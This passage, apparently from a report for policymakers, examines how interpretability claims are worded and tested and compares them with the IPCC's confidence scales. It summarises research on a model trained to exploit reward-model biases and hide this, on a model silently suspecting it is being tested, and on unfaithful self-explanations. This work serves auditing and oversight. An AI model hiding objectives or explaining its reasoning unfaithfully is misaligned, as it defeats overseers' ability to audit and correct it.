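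| Level | Wording | Evidence the wording needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" | Observation, such as a probe or a record of when a feature is active |
| 2. Intervention | "causally affects", "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" | A change to the model, such as patching, ablation or adding a direction to the activations |
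| 3. Counterfactual | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" | A test that the part is necessary, that the proposed mechanism fully explains the behaviour, or that no other mechanism would |

The claim gap is the level of the wording minus the level of the method, or zero if that number is negative. Suppose a paper claims "The model encodes refusal in layer 12" based on a probe with 92% accuracy. "Encodes" is at level 3 and a probe is at level 1, so the gap is 2. If the researchers had also patched layer 12 and found that refusals changed, the gap would be 1. With the probe alone, they could have reduced the gap to zero by writing "refusal is decodable from layer 12".

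Writing "may encode" would not have closed the gap between claim and method, because the codebook scores a hedged claim at the level of its verb and records the hedge only as lower confidence in the rating. A researcher who describes a patching result as a correlation gets a zero rather than a minus one, so understatement in one paper doesn't offset overstatement in another.

The paper classifies its most important verb, "encodes", inconsistently. Its closing checklist, meant to help researchers match their claims to their evidence, lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an *association*. By that checklist, the invented claim about layer 12 does not go beyond its evidence. A legislator has little chance of knowing what a developer means by "encodes" if one team can place the word at both ends of the scale in the same paper.

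The phrase "the circuit" causes a different difficulty. The codebook counts the definite article as a sign of level 3 because it suggests that no other circuit performs the same function. But elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues explain that mistaking *a* circuit for the only one is not a mismatch of levels, since the experiment may be of the right kind but not rule out alternatives. Both faults can mislead a reader, but a researcher would have to fix them in different ways, and the gap score does not distinguish between them.

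### What the study found

One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) went beyond what their methods showed. The gap was one level for 41.1% of the 185 and two levels for 12.4%. In a typical one-level case, researchers had patched activations and then wrote that a component "performs" a task or that they had found "the circuit". In a typical two-level case, they had trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

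The breakdown by method puts 36 claims at the level of observation, 150 at the level of intervention and none at the top level. Any claim that used "encodes" or "the circuit" therefore scored a gap automatically, so the 53.5% largely measures how often researchers use such words. This could mean that researchers in the field hardly ever run the experiments needed to justify those words, or that the codebook defines the top level so strictly that almost no real experiment can reach it.

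The two-level gaps are more worrying. They can arise only when researchers observed a model without changing anything in it, and nearly two thirds of the claims based on such observation (23 of 36) used top-level wording. In those cases nobody had checked whether the part in question affected what the model does.

Papers that set out to discover circuits had the highest rate. On average, 64% of the claims in each of these 16 papers had a gap, compared with 35% in seven papers on applied or production systems. These groups are small, but the difference makes sense, because applied papers mostly report how well a system works, which doesn't require saying what the model "represents". Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 paper by Kramár and others on probes that monitor a model in production. It contains sentences like "probes fail to generalise", which describe the tool's performance without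 making claims about what happens inside the model.

### How much the figure depends on the scoring

Joshi and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples of whole papers from their 50, because claims from the same paper tend to resemble each other. The interval accounts for chance in which papers they included, but not for disagreement over how to score a claim, which turned out to matter more.

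Seven language models from six developers rescored all the claims with the same codebook. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4% of them and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, the original annotator, was one of the seven, and this time it found gaps in only 41.9%. In the first round it had worked interactively, with tools for finding papers and people refining the process, whereas the rerun used one fixed prompt per claim. Joshi and colleagues say they expected a difference, but the result still changed by more than eleven percentage points with the same model and codebook.

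The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method. For the level of the wording it was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance, and all seven models gave the same rating to only about a third of the claims. Even this agreement may overstate how reliable the scoring is, since the models learned from much of the same literature and could share biases as a result. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where in a paper the claim appeared, though in two cases the model had missed that the study included an intervention.

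Some of the gaps come only from a definite article or a conventional verb. For example, "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims of this kind, the rate fell to 47.0%, and they regard 47% to 54% as the robust range. That range seems too narrow, given how much the seven models differed. "Between a third and two thirds" would be a safer summary.

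Hedging within the claims themselves probably matters less than one might expect, since the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. But the scoring ignores hedges elsewhere in a paper. Researchers who write "the circuit" in the abstract and admit in the discussion that other circuits may exist get the same score as researchers who never admit it. Joshi and colleagues deliberately scored papers this way to measure what someone who only skims a paper might take from it.

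They warn readers not to use the gap rate as proof that the field's findings are "untrustworthy". A paper can claim more than its methods show and still be right. One of the papers they used to calibrate the scoring described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. That wording scored a gap, yet several other groups have replicated the findings. Finding out whether an explanation is right requires testing it, which the pilot study did not do.

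A smaller audit by human reviewers, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), examined whether researchers state the conditions under which their experiments would support a causal conclusion. For example, researchers who patch a component usually assume that the patch doesn't activate another, dormant pathway that produces the same effect. None of the ten well-known papers reviewed had a section listing such assumptions. In eight of them, the authors offered a good test score as support for a causal claim without properly separating the two. The other two were critiques of the tests.

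Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. The coders also found no section on assumptions, but this adds almost no evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts don't include such sections. Their agreement on what kind of causal claim each abstract made is more informative. Alpha was 0.57, practically the same as for the language models on claim wording. The two groups answered different questions about different papers, but it looks as though the wording itself is hard for both people and models to classify.

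Health research has a similar problem. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) collects several audits, including *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018). Haber and colleagues took the 50 health studies that people shared most on social media in 2015, and expert reviewers judged the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the media articles. These reviewers judged whether a paper's language was too strong, while the pilot study counted every claim that a reader *could* take too strongly, so the difference between 34% and the pilot study's 53.5% doesn't show that interpretability researchers are more careless.

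### How "mechanistic" lost its precise meaning

The field's name has changed in the same way as its verbs. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. At the time, most interpretability work in machine learning dealt with image classifiers and used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to a model's answer. Researchers were growing sceptical of these maps, and Olah wanted a name that set the study of circuits apart from them. "Mechanistic" referred to *causal mechanisms*, the processes by which causes produce effects.

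*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identified at least four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Some researchers still reserved it for work that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network. Others applied it to any research that describes a model's internals, even without tests of cause and effect. It could also refer to a community, many of whose members had come to the subject through worries about AI risk and at first published mostly on blogs and forums. Finally, it could mean all research on interpreting AI models.

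The boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability work became hard to defend. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic, but classified the paper he credited with the technique, which was about editing facts in language models, as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that students and funders were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, so language researchers who had been doing comparable work for years began to adopt the label.

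Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported that usage was still inconsistent. To be mechanistic, they said, an analysis must deal with the model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't qualify, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers then alter the direction it found and see what happens.

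This would restore much of the original meaning, but even a strict label would still cover a wide range of evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is "a much weaker claim" than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it, yet both would meet their conditions. An official who reads that a developer has "mechanistic evidence" for a safety claim would still have to ask what the researchers changed in the model and what effect that had.

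### Whether policymakers draw the stronger conclusion

Joshi and colleagues had policymakers in mind when they decided to take wording at face value. But they studied only texts and didn't ask any officials what "encodes" or "the circuit" conveyed to them. Officials might read such words as loosely as many researchers do. They might also ignore the wording and rely on the company's reputation or what an adviser tells them.

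Milder verbs may not help much either. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) reports experiments in which people inferred a causal link even from "X is associated with Y". If officials read the same way, a developer could replace "the model encodes refusal here" with "activity here is associated with refusal" and reduce its claim gap to zero without much changing what officials believe. To test this, someone would have to show officials the same result in both wordings and ask what they think the researchers demonstrated.

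## Which tests separate a sound explanation from a plausible one

A cautiously worded explanation of a model can still be wrong. A term like "high confidence" should rest on evidence that can be graded, with the top grades going to explanations that passed tests a wrong one would probably have failed. Interpretability researchers now have several such tests, and some findings that had looked convincing did badly on them. Researchers can run their method on an untrained network, copy a component's activity into the model's run on a new prompt, decide beforehand which result would count against their explanation, or try to recover a secret that colleagues have trained into a model.

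### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it compared so many spots that some matched by chance and did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent check for AI. Researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers, repeat their analysis, and see whether they still get an explanation. The random network has learned nothing, so any explanation they get from it must come from the input text, the network's design or the method itself.

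Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of features introduced earlier, have trouble with this check. Researchers usually score them by having a language model describe what activates each feature, then having a model use only that description to identify text that activates it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a typical version of the score for single neurons. For each of 100 neurons, the model sorts 20 new examples, half of which activate the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. A network designed to be readable scored 0.87, and an ordinary network that predicts text equally well scored 0.61.

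Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined whether such scores depend on training. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and built autoencoders for the trained models and for versions with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model meaningless input, giving each word fragment a new random code every time it appeared. Another language model described and tested 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Training made a clearer difference in the smallest models.

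A random network can score well because its activations still carry information about which word it received. If a feature responds only to the word "bleach", the description "responds to the word bleach" is accurate and will earn a high score. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different word fragments set off each feature. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few fragments at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Training had therefore made a difference that the usual score did not reflect. The researchers do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

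A high score of this type is evidence that someone has correctly described when a feature is active. It doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training or uses it. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for Goodfire's neuron descriptions is a score of the same general type, and it would be more informative alongside the score for a random network. Their harder test, which used the descriptions to repair the damage from removing a neuron, is less affected by this problem, because a random network already predicts text so badly that removing a neuron can do little damage.

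Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test. Suppose a probe predicts refusals with 90% accuracy. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 100 random versions of the network and counts how many of these probes do at least as well. Adding one to that count and dividing by 101 gives a p-value, the probability of getting such a good result if training had contributed nothing. If seven of the probes reach 90%, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 for significance. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

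Researchers compared three probes with probes on randomised versions of the same models. The first predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The second identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The third predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here the researchers kept the codes the model had learned for each word fragment and randomised only the layers after them. Those codes alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better. A researcher could fairly say that the trained final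 layers add something about geography to what the words already carry.

A probe that fails the test may still have found real information. Much of the information BERT needs to identify a word's part of speech is in the word itself, and random layers preserve it. Similarly, a probe that predicts refusals equally well on a random network is probably detecting dangerous words in the prompt. It could still be a useful alarm, but it would not be evidence of how the model decides to refuse.

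The test takes little compute. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a result below the 0.05 threshold, and some variants, such as scrambling the activations at one layer, need at most one extra run of the model. Méloux and colleagues also call passing the test a low bar, since it rules out only one kind of mistake.

### Moving a component's activity into a new prompt

A finding can pass a null test and still be wrong about what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies four increasingly demanding tests to attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Quirke first switched heads off to see whether the model got worse at one kind of task, such as adding clock times, without getting much worse at others. Quirke then trained a simple classifier to read the type of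 task from the heads' activations. In the third test, Quirke switched heads off again and restored their normal activity to see whether this repaired the damage.

Researchers often rely on some combination of these three results when they say that a head "performs" a task. In the fourth, harder test, Quirke copied a head's activity from a prompt for one computation into a prompt for another. If the head carries the instruction to add, the model should now add even when the prompt is for subtraction.

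Clock arithmetic in the open model Qwen2.5-7B looked like a promising case. Switching off five selected attention heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its normal value, but never below about 60% on other kinds of task. Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring the leading head's activity at the words of the prompt, but only 6% by restoring it at the words of the answer. The model evidently needed this head while reading the question.

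Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the answer to the addition became about 3.4 times as probable. When the copied activity came from a prompt that asked for the *same* computation as the target, the equivalent figure was about 3.8. Without this comparison, the first result would have looked like a success. The comparison shows that the head was carrying something general about the other prompt rather than the instruction to add. The evidence supports the claim that the model needs these heads for clock arithmetic, but not the claim that they signal which operation to perform.

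Quirke ran all four tests on some heads and groups of heads. Eight of these mattered mainly while the model was reading the prompt, and all eight failed the transfer test. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task. The transfer test may also be too weak to detect some real mechanisms. When Quirke used it to insert a known task signal into an ambiguous prompt, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, and the heads that failed were tested in that harder situation. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that the models have a transferable signal.

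The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 meets this standard fairly well. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, so its effect carries over to prompts very different from the ones that normally trigger it.

### Choosing in advance what would refute a claim

Researchers who choose their controls after seeing the results can keep only the ones their finding passes. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that they specify the control that would defeat a claim before they run the decisive test. Psychologists began publicly registering their analyses in advance for a similar reason, after many of their published findings turned out to be false.

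Eftekharizadeh applied the idea to models' explanations of their own answers. Each model received multiple-choice questions with an added sentence stating that an expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study attributed their answer to the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer. They might have been drawing on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, or making up a reason from the answer alone. Nobody can tell which by reading the explanations, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the expert's opinion was still having an effect. Each kind of sign had its own control:

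| Apparent evidence | What else could produce it | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for writing fluent text in general | Other components of similar general importance account for as much |
| Copying activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would disturb it | Activity from a run in which the expert named a different option changes it as much |
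| A direction in the activations predicts which option the expert named | The model holds the information but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has an equal effect |

The scrambled labels were especially useful. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that identified the expert's option almost perfectly. In all three repetitions, altering the activations along it had a larger effect on what the model was likely to write next than altering them along a comparable random direction. However, a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which could not represent the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A researcher who had planned only the random comparison would have missed this and reported a success.

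None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control test in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with this caveat and did not change the rule.

Eftekharizadeh also limited how often anyone could look at the answers, building the methods on one set of questions, fixing the remaining choices on a second, and analysing a third only once. A failure on the third set supports only the verdict "not established", because the expert's opinion might reach the explanation by an untested route. A pass permits the claim, provided that the interventions were comparable. An outsider can give the pass full credit only if a dated record shows that the control came first.

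### What a margin of error covers

Every test of this kind uses a limited number of prompts, so its score has a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to calculate one for experiments that change a model's internals. Suppose a developer claims that a particular group of components decides whether its model refuses. The procedure would go like this:

1. The developer states which prompts the claim covers, for example a collection of 50,000 dangerous requests in English.
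2. It states which interventions the claim covers, for example replacing the group's activity with its activity on a randomly chosen harmless request.
3. It defines a score between 0 and 1 for each trial. Here a trial scores 1 if the model stops refusing, as the explanation predicts, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It draws a prompt and an intervention at random, runs the model, records the score, and repeats this as many times as it had planned.
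5. It reports the average score with an interval around it.

Say the developer runs 1,000 independent trials and 900 succeed, for an average of 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives the margin of error as

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of trials and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true average. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 2/0.05 is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root of that is 0.043. The developer can report 0.90 plus or minus 0.043, or roughly 0.86 to 0.94. If it repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. Hoeffding's formula is cautious. Since each trial here either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial calculation would give a narrower interval of about 0.88 to 0.92.

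Both calculations assume that the developer chose the number of trials beforehand. If it instead checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, the interval will be too narrow. Asiaee gives a version that stays valid however often the developer looks. In its simplest form, the margin after 1,000 trials grows to about 0.095. More complex formulas that account for how much the scores vary can recover most of the lost precision, and in Asiaee's experiments they cut the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30. A developer that tests 20 explanations and reports the best one also has to widen its interval. The simplest correction divides δ by 20, which raises the original margin from 0.043 to 0.058.

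The interval applies only to the prompts and interventions in the first two steps. Asiaee shows how much the choice of interventions can matter, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The explanation was a cut-down copy of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee tested it by replacing some of those units' values, in both networks, with values from another image and checking whether the two still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the best copy agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A report could give either figure as the explanation's "fidelity", with a narrow and correct margin of error.

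In the refusal example, the interval would not cover requests in other languages or jailbreaks invented after the test. An average can also hide a serious gap within the collection. If 5% of the requests concerned nerve agents, the explanation could fail on every one of them and still score 0.90 overall if it held for about 95% of the rest.

A high score does not rule out other explanations either. Asiaee also tested explanations of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The test measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned when Asiaee restored the activity of selected attention heads on a corrupted prompt. Restoring a group of 13 heads brought back 97.2% of that preference, and restoring a group of three brought back 96.4%. Both groups passed a 90% threshold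 after little more than 100 trials. One researcher could therefore identify the three heads as the mechanism and another could identify all 13, both with excellent certified scores.

Méloux and colleagues explain how such ties can arise. If a model has two separate pathways that can each produce a refusal, a researcher who disables everything except the first would find that the model still refuses, and could conclude that this pathway is the circuit. Another researcher who keeps only the second could conclude, with an equally perfect score, that the second is the circuit. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help if the pathways are equally simple. The researchers could discover their mistake by disabling one pathway at a time, since the model would still refuse in both cases. Repeating the original tests would only shrink the margin of error around two incompatible answers. When the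 evidence fits several explanations equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them.

### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a method on a model with a known secret that they or their colleagues planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders this way. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In the autoencoders the researchers evaluated, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

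Training doesn't reward true statements, and the descriptions contain many false ones. The easiest to catch are those about the text the model was reading. One description named a specific historical source that the text, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and that further training did not make them rarer. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for nearby words. These checks only work for statements about the text, but an auditor would mostly want to know whether statements about the model's own reasoning are true.

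For that, the researchers reused a model from a 2025 auditing game, an exercise like the one Amodei cited as evidence of progress. Marks and others had given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to score answers during training. The biases included favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

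In the 2026 version of the game, an AI agent investigated the model and won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in its graders. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the game. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search the data from every stage of training. It gave no advantage to agents that could search only the first-stage data, because they often found the invented documents there almost at once. It also did little to help agents find more of the individual biases.

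The researchers made two choices that a real auditor might not get right. They used a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the reports, and changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model because they had found that the previous instructions undervalued it. They checked the new instructions against their own grades for 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but the size of the tool's advantage depends partly on the grading rules.

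The game is evidence that the tool can help an auditor find this kind of hidden objective in this model. It provides little evidence about objectives that arise by accident. Because the model always had a hidden objective, the game also can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

One case from Anthropic's real audits partly fills the first of these gaps. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, often well before it switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. Nobody had planted this fault, and the training data independently confirmed the diagnosis.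 However, this is a single success, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

Some of the most important questions have no known answer to check against. One is how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested without saying so. To measure this, researchers took 50 random points from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any point mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The measure fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested.

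This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but the researchers warn against reading it as a probability. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time. On one evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test. An official could use it to compare two sets of tests, but not to say how often the model suspected a test.

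### How far to trust an activation oracle's own confidence

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A developer might ask one whether a model is hiding something, and then how sure it is of its answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether that confidence is reliable, using models trained to give hints about a secret word but never write it. The oracle had to name the word from the activations alone, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong.

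They tested four oracles with 20 secret words and obtained a confidence for each answer in five ways. They ran 6,000 trials for each combination of oracle and method. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

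| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error (percentage points) | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 56–78 | 40–53% |
| Probability the oracle assigns to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43 | 64–81% |
| Probability of the words in its answer | 22–43% | 4–26 | 67–91% |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 6–18 | 72–89% |
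| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 8–13 | 92–96% |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless as a guide to whether they were right. One oracle gave its confidence as 100 almost every time and was right in 22% of trials. Another was, on average, more confident when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracles learned to sound sure from ordinary chat training. A developer can still get information about an oracle's reliability in other ways, for instance by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer comes back. In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while repeated questioning gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

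The best method required a list of the possible answers. The list also made the oracles more accurate, because oracles answering freely often used their one attempt on generic words such as "secret" or "password". With the list, for every oracle, at least nine in ten of the answers in the more confident half were correct. The study therefore supports a strong but narrow claim: for oracles of this type, on this task, the right method can produce confidence that roughly matches how often the answers are correct.

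All four oracles came from the same training recipe, and a single secret word is much simpler than a hidden objective. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have no list of 20 candidates and no solved examples for adjusting the confidence scores. The researchers consider this case the hardest and most important. They suggest using agreement between repeated answers, or the probability of the answer's words, to decide which answers to investigate first. On this task, both methods ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least two thirds of the time. That is accurate enough for prioritizing leads, but not for reporting a percentage to a regulator.

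## How the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales work, and how authors use them

Climate scientists often have evidence worth reporting but no sound way to turn it into a percentage. The IPCC therefore has rules on when its authors should use its confidence scale and when they may use its likelihood scale. The rules fit on a few pages, and most authors who have commented on them approve. But authors apply them in quite different ways, and many do not read "likely (medium confidence)" as the rules intend.

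The IPCC's authors are mostly academics and government scientists who review published research on top of their normal jobs. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting it. Each group writes long chapters with executive summaries, plus a short Summary for Policymakers that governments approve sentence by sentence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the current rules for stating confidence and likelihood. The IPCC kept them for its sixth report, completed in 2023.

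### Rating the evidence and the agreement

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust. They consider its type (theory, measurements, models, knowledge of the mechanism, expert judgement), its amount, its quality and its consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research agree.

The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means how widely scientists in the field, not just the authors on the team, accept the finding. It differs from consistency, because ten studies that share a flaw may give consistent results that most specialists still doubt.

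There are nine possible combinations of the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors what to do with six of them:

| Evidence and agreement | What the authors should write |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level, or a probability if the evidence allows one |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | The same where possible, otherwise the two ratings, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement" |
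| Limited evidence and low agreement | Only the two ratings |

These rules don't cover the other three combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement. The general advice is to give a confidence level whenever possible.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. The guidance has a diagram of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, with darker shading towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. The diagram doesn't assign a confidence level to any combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately left this flexible, so one team could rate a finding with medium evidence and high agreement as "medium confidence" and another as "high confidence", and both would be following the rules. Authors should use the two lowest levels only for matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting those findings.

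Confidence in this sense is not a probability. "High confidence" has no percentage attached, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading one into it.

In *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), Allan, Arias and colleagues summarise the physical science and use most of these options. They have high confidence that oxygen levels have dropped in many parts of the upper ocean since the middle of the 20th century, but only medium confidence that people contributed to the drop. For human influence on the loss of Antarctic ice, they report "limited evidence, with medium agreement" and give no confidence level. They call it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The rules allow such plain statements of fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

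### When authors may add a probability

Authors can use a likelihood term if they have grounds for a probability, such as a statistical analysis, a set of model runs or a formal survey of experts. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If authors know whether a quantity will rise or fall, or roughly how large it is, they should give a confidence level where they can. If they can give a range for the quantity, they should try to state how likely that range is. If they can work out a full probability distribution, they should publish it.

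These are the official terms. The IPCC had used the three marked with an asterisk in its previous report, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow them "when appropriate".

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
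| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is more likely than not, likely, very likely and extremely likely. "Likely" is defined as 66–100%, but a reader would reasonably take it to mean about 66–90%, assuming that authors who could justify "very likely" would have written that instead. The overlap is useful to authors who know that a probability is at least 66% but not how much higher it is. It also makes their calibration harder to check. If a report marked 100 findings as "likely", the authors would have used the word correctly whether 70 or all 100 turned out to be true.

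"About as likely as not" is a judgement of probability, so authors who have no idea how probable something is should use the ratings for evidence and agreement instead. When authors have a more exact figure, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give the figure rather than a word.

IPCC authors who give a probability should normally have high or very high confidence in the analysis behind it. They don't need to state that confidence, but they should say so if it is lower. A "very likely" with no stated confidence level therefore implies at least high confidence.

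Teams tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them. They advise authors to consider stating a risk both ways round, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. When a finding is conditional on some event, they recommend rating the event and its effects separately. For example, authors might think the collapse of an ice sheet improbable but be very sure that it would flood certain coasts. A single rating would hide how sure they are about the flooding.

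### One finding, from the evidence to the final sentence

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount by which the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In its fifth report the IPCC put it at 1.5–4.5°C, a range it called "likely", and gave no best estimate. The authors of the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 07* (2021) narrowed the range using four lines of evidence:

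- **Process understanding** adds up the physical effects that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds.
- **The instrumental record** is the warming that people have measured since the 19th century.
- **Past climates** include the last ice age and earlier warm periods.
- **Emergent constraints** start from a pattern across many climate models, for instance that the more sensitive models also show more warming since the 1970s. Researchers then use the warming that actually occurred to work out which sensitivities are plausible.

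A "very likely" range here leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. A "likely" range leaves about 17% on each side. Some lines of evidence give only an upper or a lower limit.

| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
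| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | none given | 1.5–5.0 |
| **Combined assessment** | **3** | **2.5–4.0** | **2.0–5.0** |

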